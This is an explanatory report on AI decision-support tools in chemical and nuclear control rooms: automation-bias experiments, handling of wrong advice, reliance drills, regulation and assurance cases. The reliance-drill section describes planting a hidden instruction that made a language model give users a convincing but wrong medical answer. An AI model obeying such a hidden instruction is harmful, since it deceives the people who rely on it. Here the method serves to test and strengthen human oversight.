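On these numbers, the adviser would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than 44% of emergencies, since 0.10 × 0.56 + 0.55 × 0.44 is about 0.30. But this average could hide harm in emergencies where a false reading misleads both the adviser and the crew. Researchers would need to run the test with true and false readings on the screen and report the two results separately.

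In another design, operators decide alone, then see the advice and can change their minds. This would measure how often operators keep a right decision and how often they give up a wrong one when the tool disagrees, the two rates that Lee and colleagues had to assume in 2008. But people who have already decided may defend their first answer, whereas in a real control room the advice may appear before the operator has formed a view.

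Either test needs far more people than these studies had. With 25 operators and one piece of wrong advice each, if the observed rate is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing that to five points either way would take nearly 400 independent decisions. Researchers can't collect that many by repeatedly giving the same few operators wrong advice, because the operators would stop trusting the adviser after the first one or two mistakes, and the experiment would no longer resemble a plant where the software had been right for years.

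## What operators should do with wrong or unverifiable advice

The experiments with operators measured how people respond to advice, but none tested a routine for handling advice that may be wrong. The closest published guidance covers doubtful instrument readings. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has issued such guidance for its own nuclear sites since the 1990s, and much of it also applies to software. What a crew should do depends on whether it knows that the advice is wrong, has evidence against it, or has no time to find out.

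### Advice shown to be wrong

Suppose an adviser recommends starting the standby pump because the main pump has failed, but a field operator reports that the main pump is running normally. The crew should reject the recommendation and treat the adviser as out of service until someone finds the cause of the error. If a bad reading caused the wrong diagnosis, the adviser's second-ranked diagnosis and next recommendation probably depend on the same reading.

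Similarly, DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1998) recommends marking a faulty gauge so that it does not confuse anyone later. New advice that keeps appearing on a screen is harder to ignore than a tagged gauge, so crews need a way to switch the adviser off.

The crew then returns to the written procedure. If the crew has already acted on the wrong advice, the plant may no longer match the starting point of an event-based procedure. A symptom-based procedure avoids this problem. The crew should also check for anything the wrong advice has delayed. Under DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Control Area Activities* (1993), operators start an automatic action by hand if a reading passes its limit and the action does not follow.

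Finally, someone should record the override. DOE's order *Conduct of Operations* (2026) requires narrative logs at key positions in the department's more hazardous nuclear facilities, and corrections must leave the original entry readable. A useful entry would give the advice, the readings at the time, the crew's reason for rejecting the advice and what the crew did instead. Nobody has time to write all this during an emergency, so the software should save the advice and readings automatically and let the operator add the reason afterwards. It should also save accepted advice, because a log of overrides alone would miss every case in which the crew followed a wrong recommendation.

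### Advice that conflicts with other evidence

More often, a recommendation and a reading will disagree, without proof that either is wrong. DOE tells operators to believe their instruments unless something disproves them, and to confirm an unusual reading with a second instrument or a related measurement. For instance, if a pump's "on" light is dark but the flow gauge shows normal flow, the pump is running. With an AI adviser, the second instrument must be one the model does not use. The crew can choose one only if the screen lists the model's inputs.

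The crew can also look for a symptom that the diagnosis predicts, ideally one that the rival explanation does not. In the earlier distillation column example, a high pressure reading fits both a loss of cooling water and a drifting pressure gauge. The crew can tell them apart by checking the cooling water flow, which stays normal if only the gauge has drifted.

Comparing two sources sometimes reveals a conflict without showing which source is right. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a nuclear plant where two gauges for the same water basin disagreed by about a foot in November 2012. One showed enough water and the other too little. The operators decided that the gauge with the lower reading had failed. Five weeks later, workers found that this gauge was the accurate one, and the operators topped up the basin. They could have done this on the first day with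 little downside, without knowing which gauge to believe. DOE advises putting safety above production when in doubt, which here would have meant adding the water.

The same principle helps operators judge when to follow the rule about believing instruments. The engineer Jackson Udy describes an accident at a California refinery in the 1990s, in which the temperature at a reactor's outlet went off the top of the scale. The operator doubted the reading and did not release the pressure, which would have stopped the reaction. The fire and explosion killed one person and injured 46. That operator should have believed the instrument because its reading was a warning, whereas the operator at Texas City should have doubted a reading that was reassuring.

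A crew should act on a warning until someone disproves it, but confirm a reassurance before relying on it. For example, advice to continue filling a tank needs more support than advice to stop. This approach will cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

A second person can help if they start from different evidence. Nuclear crews in the US have a shift technical advisor, who does not operate the equipment and independently assesses whether the crew is responding properly. The advisor is a natural choice to check an AI recommendation. But if the advisor begins by reading the same recommendation as everyone else, the crew may lose its only independent opinion.

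### Advice that nobody can check in time

A recommendation is unverifiable if the operator cannot check it independently in the time available. The usual response is the fallback action, which is to follow the written procedure or shut the plant down. During an emergency, DOE lets operators put a facility into a safe condition without asking first and inform their supervisor afterwards. They may also cut power or production on their own authority if the emergency procedures call for it. Waiting for permission could use up the time needed for the fallback action.

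DOE's 2026 order describes operator aids as "conveniences, not operational requirements". The rule seems to be written for posted notes and diagrams, since it also says that aids must not obscure equipment. It suits AI advice just as well, because a crew that cannot carry out the procedure without the adviser has no fallback.

However, a rule against ever following unchecked advice would be too strict. A written procedure can be slow, and an emergency shutdown strains equipment. Some advice also moves the plant towards a safer state. If the adviser recommends cutting the feed to an overfull tower and is wrong, the owner loses only some production.

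### How much testing each step has had

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey came closest to testing whether people check advice against other readings. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), they had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A software aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and listed steps for dealing with them. The students could call up all the tank levels and flows needed to check it. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, missed two and then misdiagnosed the last one.

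Although the experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail, 74% followed the false diagnosis. Most of them had not looked at every relevant reading, but about a fifth had seen everything they needed to disprove the diagnosis and followed it anyway. It might help if the aid stated in advance which reading would prove its diagnosis wrong.

The students who caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. This supports checking the readings, though careful people may also be better at diagnosis. The earlier worked example assumed that operators would catch 70% of wrong advice when their own readings were true, but only 26% of the students caught the error, and each faced only one false diagnosis. Licensed operators might do better.

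| Step | Evidence from tests with people |
|---|---|
| Compare with an instrument the model does not use | Partial. Students who checked more readings caught more false advice, but nobody told them to choose independent instruments |
| Look for a symptom that the diagnosis predicts | None for AI advice, so this is judgement |
| Return to the written procedure | Weak. One crew of two kept a simulated reactor cool in four runs with false displays, but had no AI |
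| Move to a safe state | None for AI advice, so this is judgement based on long practice |
| Record the override | None for AI advice, so this is judgement |

### When to follow and when to check

The choice between following, checking and falling back depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, G the gain from following right advice and L the loss from following wrong advice, with both measured against the fallback action. The fallback then counts as zero, and following the advice unchecked is worth, on average:

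pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p exceeds L/(L + G). Suppose that, compared with a shutdown, right advice would reduce losses by one unit (G = 1) and wrong advice would increase them by nine (L = 9). The threshold is then 9/10, so the crew should follow unchecked advice only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. For advice to cut the feed, L might be 1 and G might be 4. The threshold would then be 20%, so even a mediocre adviser would be worth following.

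A perfect check would let the crew follow right advice and fall back when the advice is wrong. This is worth pG before subtracting any loss caused by checking. The table shows the largest such loss a crew should accept for a perfect check when L is 9 and G is 1.

| Chance that the advice is right | Value of following unchecked | Best choice without a check | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
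| 50% | −4.00 | Fall back | 0.50 |
| 80% | −1.00 | Fall back | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0 | Either | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.50 | Follow | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.90 | Follow | 0.09 |

At 95%, the advice has passed the threshold, but a check is still worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 0.45, which is the 5% chance of wrong advice multiplied by the loss of 9. Checking is most valuable at the threshold, where the crew has the least reason to prefer one action over the other.

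Real checks are imperfect. If the crew's own screen shows the same false reading, a check might catch only 20% of wrong advice. When 95% of the advice is correct, the benefit of checking would then be 0.09 instead of 0.45. If the check also led the crew to reject one in ten correct recommendations, those rejections would subtract 0.095, and checking would do slightly more harm than good.

### Why p is uncertain and delay matters

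A tool's accuracy in testing is an average over many emergencies, so it may differ from p, the chance that the tool is right in the current one. Choi and Lee's diagnostic network was right in every simulated accident when the sensors worked, but only 60% of the time when the steam-radiation sensor was faulty. With a threshold of 90%, a crew should follow the network's advice when the sensors work but not when that sensor is faulty, and the crew may have no way of telling whether it is faulty.

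Experience with the tool doesn't settle how reliable its advice is either. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of a failure with a rate of 0.1%, so rare that a typical user never sees it. Even to show that the advice has more than a 90% chance of being right, an owner would need about 30 independent emergencies without an error, all reasonably similar to the present one.

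Delay can change the answer even when p is known. Xiao and colleagues, following NRC guidance, assume that the time a control-room crew needs for a task follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail of slow responses. If m is the median time needed and T is the time available, the chance of being late is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / 0.28)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the crew typically needs 60 seconds to act and has 90, the chance of being late is 7%. A check that adds 20 seconds to the typical time raises that chance to 34%. If being late means a loss of five units, the delay adds about 1.3 units to the expected loss, more than any check in the table is worth. The crew should then follow the advice at once if p is 95%, and take the fallback at once if p is 80%.

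Waiting can also make the fallback worse, for example when the written procedure needs 20 minutes and only five remain. Suppose its likely outcome is now six units worse, while the results of following right or wrong advice stay the same. G rises from 1 to 7, L falls from 9 to 3, and the threshold drops from 90% to 30%. Advice that the crew was right to refuse earlier is now worth following. A crew under this much pressure is unlikely to judge this well, so the procedure should set a deadline for taking the fallback.

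People do not naturally adjust their checking in this way. *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a review by Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), reports that high risk can make people more accurate but slower, because they spend longer verifying the automation's output. In other situations, high risk leads them to rely on automation more.

Operators cannot do these calculations during an emergency. Engineers would have to do them in advance for each kind of recommendation and label it "follow", "check first" or "never follow unchecked". Rough estimates would often be enough. For example, if wrong advice could destroy a vessel and right advice would save an hour's production, the rule favours the fallback for almost any plausible value of p.

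### Displays and prompts

Designers have much freedom in how they present advice. The NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room designs cover decision aids and, separately, faulty instruments and displays. But the criteria are not requirements, and a reviewer may accept a design that departs from them.

One option is to show operators how uncertain the model is. A figure of 95% is useful if about 95 in 100 such recommendations turn out to be right, because the crew or its procedures can then compare it with the threshold. If a sensor is faulty, the screen can still show 95% when fewer of the recommendations are right. There is also little evidence on how operators would use such a display. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers and found that nobody had yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of a nuclear plant. In mid-2025 they were running experiments on colour-coded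 confidence levels. They also warn that operators can miss the important message if a language model shows too much of the material it has retrieved.

The system could also show which readings its advice depends on, which would help an operator find an instrument that the model does not use. But explanations do not necessarily make people more critical. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people online to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI adviser was right in 11 of 15 cases. For about half the participants, it highlighted the three facts that best supported its prediction. These participants were not significantly less likely to accept wrong advice.

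That result is less surprising given that the explanations listed supporting facts, which give the reader no reason to object. A control-room display might do better if it also listed the readings that do not fit the diagnosis. Spillner and colleagues did not test this, and their task did not involve a plant or an emergency.

A third design, meant to encourage independent thought, requires operators to give their own diagnosis before they see the advice. In the same experiment, it instead raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6. People who answered first changed their minds 35% of the time when the adviser disagreed with them.

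Spillner and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest the opposite. In one, answering before seeing the advice made people less likely to accept it when it was wrong. In another, veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI. Amazu and colleagues' proposal to hide the advice until an operator asks for it is therefore still plausible, but a plant should test it with its own crews. The extra step also takes time, so it suits a slow upset better than a fast one.

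The last common design is an approval gate, which stops the software from acting until a person agrees. The gate lets the operator refuse but provides no new information. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the software could not carry out its own advice, so the students had to open a menu and send the repair order themselves. Even so, 74% sent the wrong one.

### NuHF-Claw

NuHF-Claw, Xiao and colleagues' system for a gas-cooled reactor, has a more elaborate gate. The system identifies the event, finds the matching procedure and estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake.

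The software links the procedure to the operator's screens using a map built from recordings of operators at work. A simulated operator then carries out the steps to estimate how long a real one would need. This simulation uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human attention, memory and movement, and a language model writes the code for each run. The gate combines the time estimate and the estimated chance of a mistake into one risk figure. The software may help the operator move between screens if the risk is low, but the operator must approve any action if it is high.

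Every later step depends on the first diagnosis, which the gate does not check. A second diagnosis from different sensors and a check of the critical safety functions independent of the network would both help.

The gate also requires an operator's approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when they are least able to judge a suggestion. The system's workload estimates could be better used to choose who checks the advice. In the simulated event, it gave one operator a workload score of 56 and two colleagues scores of 33 and 37, so one of those colleagues would be a more sensible choice.

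In Xiao and colleagues' simulator trial, a generator disconnected from part of the plant's electrical supply. The graduate students who took part received a bonus for working quickly, and each took 20 to 40 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as both three and six, but six fits the total time of about three hours better.

The simulated operator's times closely matched the students' recorded mouse movements, and its workload estimates agreed with their questionnaires. This is some evidence that the system can predict how fast people will work and how hard they will find it. However, Xiao and colleagues report no case in which the gate held back a bad suggestion, and they do not compare people with and without the system. They state in the abstract that the experiment showed the system constraining unsafe recommendations, but the reported results do not support that.

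The students also circled each action on a paper card before taking it and crossed it off afterwards. Xiao and colleagues credit the card with eliminating skipped steps, although they had no comparison group that worked without it.

### Practising with wrong advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing users by secretly putting mistakes into an AI system's advice. A user who notices and rejects the mistake passes, and one who follows it may be relying on the system too much. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

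The organisers first choose a mistake that is serious enough to matter but not too obvious. They then assess the risk, run the drill and check whether it caused any harm. They help the people who failed, first with a simple warning and then with training if necessary. With a language model, they can produce the mistakes by adding a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Hunter and colleagues showed that such an instruction made GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, give a wrong medical answer with a convincing explanation.

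They accept that a live drill would always be too dangerous in some workplaces, and give the control of nuclear weapons as an example. The same is surely true of a plant in an emergency, so crews should do these drills only in a training simulator. Drills there are less realistic, because people in a simulator expect trouble.

Hunter and colleagues did not test their proposal, but Bahner and colleagues tested a similar kind of training. During one group's practice, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. The other group was only told that failures were possible. When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the second group failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of the first. By the next missed fault, the groups performed about equally, so the second group seems to have learned the same lesson from a single real failure.

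The practice did not stop people from following the false diagnosis at the end, which both groups did about equally often. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse, that false diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the plant more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A plant's drills should therefore include missed faults, false diagnoses, correct diagnoses with bad recommendations, and advice based on a false reading.

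We do not know how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that a failure of the aid affects people more strongly than a period of good performance. But Bahner and colleagues' students were trained and tested in one four-hour session, while a control-room operator might go months before needing the lesson. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Both findings can be true if drills make the bias less common without removing it, so an owner should not assume that a trained crew will catch wrong advice.

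Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can also make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or turn to other AI tools that nobody monitors. A drill that contained only wrong advice would reward people for rejecting everything, so instructors should include correct recommendations and count rejecting one as a mistake too.

### Responsibility without the means to check

An operator may have 30 seconds to approve a recommendation and no independent reading to check it against. If the operator approves wrong advice and equipment is destroyed, the log will record that a human made the decision. Critics object that this is oversight in name only, because it gives the owner someone to blame without protecting the plant. Their objection is similar to the earlier warning from Ringstad and colleagues about relying on the operator as the last barrier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from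 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites cases in which undue reliance on automated systems has led to false legal accusations and deaths.

Operators have always been responsible for equipment that they cannot inspect. DOE said in 1993 that control-room staff remain responsible for monitoring and controlling a facility when computers run part of it. But those operators have training on the equipment and procedures for when it fails, so an AI adviser is comparable only if the owner provides the same for it.

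Another reply is that operators who cannot verify the advice can still control the decision, because they can refuse the advice and use the fallback. This is a better answer and fits the follow-or-check rule, but it depends on the fallback still being available. It also depends on managers accepting cautious decisions, because an operator who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary shutdown is not really free to refuse.

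Ringstad and colleagues propose managing AI as part of a plant's safety barriers. They treat a safety-critical task performed by an operator as part of a barrier, and engineers define that task separately for each installation. An AI adviser is one of the things that can affect how well the operator performs it. They also want companies to consider confused responsibilities and the risk of operators gradually losing skills that the software takes over.

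To apply this method properly, the owner has to ask whether an operator at that plant can check that kind of advice in the time available. If the operator cannot, the objection is correct, and the owner should not count the operator's approval as a safeguard. The owner could then withhold the advice in those situations, or treat the software as automatic control and require the much stronger evidence of reliability that automatic control needs.

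## Use in real plants, and what regulators and standards require

Companies already sell AI advisers for control rooms, and some of their software is running in chemical and energy plants. Sellers' announcements are weak evidence that these products work. The European rules for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now plant owners have to justify using an adviser mainly under older safety law.

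### What is on the market in 2026

In September 2026, ControlRooms of Austin, Texas, launched four AI agents for troubleshooting energy and chemical plants. Chemical Online published the company's press release as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. One agent learns how thousands of process variables normally move together and raises an alert when the pattern changes, before ordinary alarms sound. Another suggests what to do, using engineering knowledge, plant documents and operating procedures. The other two record operators' notes and write summaries for the next shift. ControlRooms says it is live at over 30 plants, but that figure covers the whole company and the four-agent system was new that day, so the advice agent may be running at fewer of them.

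Emerson, a large supplier of control systems, builds an adviser into its Ovation platform. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes how the adviser answers operators' typed questions from manuals, system history and a knowledge base. It shows its supporting evidence and cannot change the control logic. It also looks for anomalies, but Emerson's examples are processor load, disk space and missing software patches. Those are faults in the control computers, so on this description the product is closer to a search tool with a computer health monitor than to software that diagnoses a leaking valve.

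AI is entering nuclear power through operator training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that the simulator maker GSE Solutions will add software from the nuclear AI company Nuclearn. Instructors will be able to write scenarios in plain language and generate quizzes, performance summaries and explanations of the plant's physics. Nuclearn also plans to build decision support for operators. A wrong explanation in a simulator cannot directly damage a reactor, but a trainee could later rely on it in the control room.

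Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) stated that nobody had yet used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions at civil nuclear sites. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found only limited examples of AI in operation, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Neither statement rules out the use of AI advisers that their owners do not class as safety-related.

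### What a field record would have to count

An owner judging an adviser from real use needs to know how many alerts it raised, how many were correct, how often operators overrode it and how many real events it missed. Suppose an adviser raises 400 alerts in a year, of which 100 point to real faults, and the plant has 125 real faults. Only one alert in four was correct and the adviser missed one fault in five, yet the seller could truthfully advertise that it caught 100 faults. If operators dismissed 310 alerts, including ten correct ones, the owner would also have an early sign that they were learning to ignore the adviser.

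The ControlRooms release gives none of these counts. It mentions benefits of tens of millions of dollars and one customer's forecast of $25 million in extra earnings by 2030. Emerson's article has no performance figures.

If a system correctly handled one emergency at each of 30 plants, that record would show only that its error rate in emergencies was below about 10%, by the 3/n rule given earlier.

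ONR's 2026 report gives accuracy figures for two tools that are still in development, neither of them for control rooms. One picks out items of radioactive waste for sorting. It detects about 80% of them, while the existing manual process has sent nothing to the wrong place. The other looks for defects in radiographs of welds, and its target is to find 90% of the serious ones, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Finding all of 29 test defects would be enough to meet that target. Control-room advisers could have targets of the same form, though it would be much harder to collect 29 real emergencies for the test.

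### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that advises plant operators could count as high-risk in two ways, both of which depend on whether it is a "safety component".

The EU AI Act can classify a decision-support system as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can therefore apply to a power station, but generally not to a chemical plant or refinery. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on pressure equipment. A system that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment.

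In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which is what the regulation calls a safety function, and components whose failure endangers people or property. The amendment's preamble excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or performance optimisation. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026 also exclude merely informative functions and require an infrastructure system to directly protect physical integrity.

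A company that sells its adviser as "user assistance" therefore has a good argument that the high-risk rules do not apply, but there are two arguments against it. First, intended purpose under the Act depends partly on sales material. The president of ControlRooms says its product is "protecting production, margin, assets and people", which would weaken the company's argument if it sold the product to a European power station. Second, the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose. Advice to keep filling an overfull tower could endanger people if an operator followed it. The definition does not specify whether an adviser still counts as such a component when the operator decides whether to act on its advice. Until a court or the final guidelines settle this, owners cannot be sure whether the high-risk rules apply to an adviser.

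The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt, so sellers have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

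The European Commission's *Article 14* is the main rule on operators for high-risk systems. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely. It requires these abilities but sets no figure for how much wrong advice people must catch. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 74% of the students followed the aid's false diagnosis even though they were free to ignore it.

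*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. For an emergency adviser, a checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but only an experiment would show whether crews press it at the right time.

Companies that supply or use AI in the EU must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A plant could therefore comply and still have operators who do not know when the AI adviser fails.

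### What nuclear regulators expect

British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the owner, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, and the owner remains legally accountable even if a supplier built the tool. ONR expects the owner to explain much more about a tool that performs a safety-critical function than about one that works in parallel with conventional measures that can control the risk. In the second case, ONR expects the owner to show only that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad safety outcome.

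ONR's 2026 report comes from a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined the weld and waste tools together. They found no fundamental reason the tools would be incompatible with existing rules. But ONR does not present the report as a formal regulatory position, and the project covered only models that do one task, learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. The report is therefore weak support for using a language model to answer open-ended questions during an emergency.

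The report also summarises ONR-commissioned research, which found that researchers do not yet have suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. ONR now sees signs that a suitable system design may make it possible to adequately demonstrate safety in some applications.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote as part of that research, argues that it is very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component by itself. Nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and its requirements are often too vague to define a failure. An owner therefore has to justify the whole system, including the operators and the conventional equipment. Adelard applies this even to tools that only supply information, and asks whether operators will have the time and knowledge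 to spot an error. This is hard to show if the owner bought the tool in order to employ less experienced staff.

Outside Britain, the nuclear documents on AI are also mostly guidance. The US, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles in 2024 on topics such as human factors, system design and maintenance over a tool's life. The NRC has a strategic plan to prepare its staff for AI, but the plan creates no new duties for plant owners. The IAEA has published an introduction to deploying AI in nuclear power, and in April 2026 it was still preparing a document on safety and security.

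### Functional safety standards and other guidance

Engineers design safety instrumented systems to two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the range is one in 10 to one in 100 times. At SIL 3, it is one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

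HSE treats an alarm and its operator as a safety instrumented system if they are claimed to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten, which is where SIL 1 begins. To claim more than that for an AI adviser and its operator, a plant owner would need the kind of evidence the standards require, including a full specification and a controlled development process. A language model trained on general text has neither of these. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

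ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. It classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it, and AI uses by how directly the AI affects a safety function. One category of use is AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, which fits many advisory systems. The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The standards bodies have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

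In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other agencies also published joint security principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, maintain human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely.

| Document | Does it bind a plant owner in December 2026? |
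|---|---|
| UK nuclear site licences and the duty to reduce risk | Yes, whatever technology the owner uses |
| EU AI Act, duty to support staff understanding | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Not yet, and later only for safety components |
| Commission guidelines on what is high-risk | No. They give the Commission's interpretation |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Not by themselves, but regulators use them as a benchmark and a licence or contract can require them |
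| ISO/IEC TR 5469, nuclear principles, and guidance on AI in operational technology | No |

### An assurance case for an adviser

Assurance is the reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often write it in three parts. The first is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the trip will act in time". The second is evidence for the claim, such as test records. Many weak cases have plenty of evidence but lack the third part, an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why tests on a cold plant are a fair guide to a hot one.

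ONR's project used three main claims: that the owner has defined the requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them. The following case expands these claims for the distillation column described earlier. The adviser recommends cutting the feed when the condenser loses cooling. It cannot act by itself, and a separate trip shuts the column down at high pressure. The top claim is that the adviser does not make the column more likely to exceed its pressure limit when cooling is lost.

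| Claim | Argument | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the dangerous cases | A tool can meet its specification and still do harm if the specification has gaps | Hazard analysis, and a list of the advice the tool may give and how fast |
| With sound readings, the advice is right often enough | The simulator behaves enough like this column for its results to carry over | Results on scenarios the developers never used, and a comparison of the simulator with plant logs |
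| A false reading rarely leads to dangerous advice | The injected faults match the ways these sensors really fail | Fault-injection results for each sensor, and maintenance records |
| Operators reject enough of the wrong advice | The crews tested are like the crews on shift | Simulator trials with right advice, wrong advice and no advice |
| The trip works even if the tool and the crew are both wrong | It shares no sensor with the adviser, and nobody can disable it on the adviser's word | Sensor and wiring drawings, trip tests, bypass rules and bypass logs |
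| All of this stays true | The owner will notice changes that make old evidence invalid | Version records, field counts and repeat tests |

The top claim covers only one column and one kind of upset. If the tool also gives advice about a blocked outlet, the owner has to extend the case to cover that advice or switch the function off.

An AI adviser's displayed confidence, such as 95%, should not be used as evidence of its reliability. Adelard warns against treating such a figure as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

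The claim about operators has the least support. None of the experiments described earlier tested licensed crews with AI advice based on a false reading. Until the plant had run its own trials, an honest owner would have to record this evidence as missing and rely mostly on the trip, not on the crew, to protect against errors.

### Relying on conventional protection

If conventional equipment will keep the plant safe whatever the software recommends, nobody needs to prove that the software is reliable, which many engineers would welcome. Bye notes that where there are parallel systems, the safety claim may rest on the traditional ones. Adelard lists this as one of three possible justifications. The others are that failures of the AI are harmless and that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates.

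The argument is sound in the right conditions. Suppose the adviser wrongly recommends raising the feed to the column. Pressure climbs, the trip closes the feed valve, and the owner loses a day's production. This works only if the trip has its own sensor, covers this hazard and acts faster than the pressure can rise, and if the crew cannot stop it.

The last condition was not met at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut the flow from the emergency pumps. Advice based on the same wrong assessment could have recommended the same action.

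Plants need ways to bypass protection, because crews have to test trips and some startups are impossible with every trip active. Suppose that in 2% of the cases where a column needs its trip, the adviser wrongly flags the trip's sensor as faulty and recommends a bypass. If the crew agrees half the time, the trip is disabled in 1% of the cases where it is needed.

| Trip fails when needed | Accidents if nobody can bypass it | Accidents if the crew can bypass it on advice |
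|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | One in 1,000 years | One in about 500 years |
| 1 time in 1,000 | One in 10,000 years | One in about 910 years |

The bypass doubles the accident rate with the ordinary trip and makes it 11 times higher with a trip that is ten times as reliable. With the bypass in place, an owner who paid for the better trip would cut the accident rate by less than half, because bad advice would disable that trip far more often than equipment failure would.

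Software rules can stop an AI adviser from recommending a bypass, but an operator could still decide to use one if the AI says that a pressure sensor "is probably reading high". The owner should therefore restrict the bypass itself, which could require a key, a time limit and a second person who has checked a separate instrument. An AI diagnosis should not count as one of the checks.

Bad advice can also raise the accident rate without disabling any protection. If an adviser's mistakes bring the column to its trip limit twice as often, the trip has twice as many chances to fail, so the accident rate doubles. An owner can check for this by counting trips before and after installing the tool.

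Some hazards have no automatic protection. No trip corrects a wrong evacuation distance, for example, and much of the usual protection may be switched off during a reactor shutdown. In other cases, the conventional check covers only one kind of mistake. In the UK waste project, a gamma detector verifies the items that the AI picks out. If it checks only those items, nothing catches the ones the AI misses. The weld project has a similar gap, since a radiographer would review every film the AI flags but only a sample of those it clears.

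Owners can also come to rely on an AI adviser without admitting it. A company may state in its safety case that it does not rely on the AI for safety, then cut a post from each shift because the software has made the work easier. If the remaining crew cannot handle an upset without the adviser, the plant's safety depends on it. A simple test is to switch the adviser off during a simulator exercise and see whether the crew copes.

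To justify an AI adviser, the owner has to show that it is better than a conventional alternative, such as the simple flow-balance check that would have exposed the rising level at Texas City. Showing that the adviser can do no harm is not enough. Adelard points out that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would pass the same test.

### Testing again after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. When engineers fix a fault in conventional software, they can usually show that the rest of the program behaves as before, but retraining a neural network can alter its answers anywhere, including in cases unrelated to the reason for the update. Adelard advises owners to expect every such change to add some errors as well as remove others.

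An adviser's average score can rise even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose an owner tests both versions on 1,000 simulated emergencies, and the old one gets 950 right and the new one 960. The new version may have fixed 30 errors and introduced 20. If most of those 20 involve ruptured steam generator tubes, the update has made the adviser more dangerous in the accident where a crew may need it most. Owners should therefore compare the two versions case by case and review every emergency that only the old one handled correctly.

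Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. ONR suggests assessing first whether a change affects the system's inputs, its data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. For an adviser, that might lead to a schedule like this:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Any of its answers | All scenarios, including those with injected faults |
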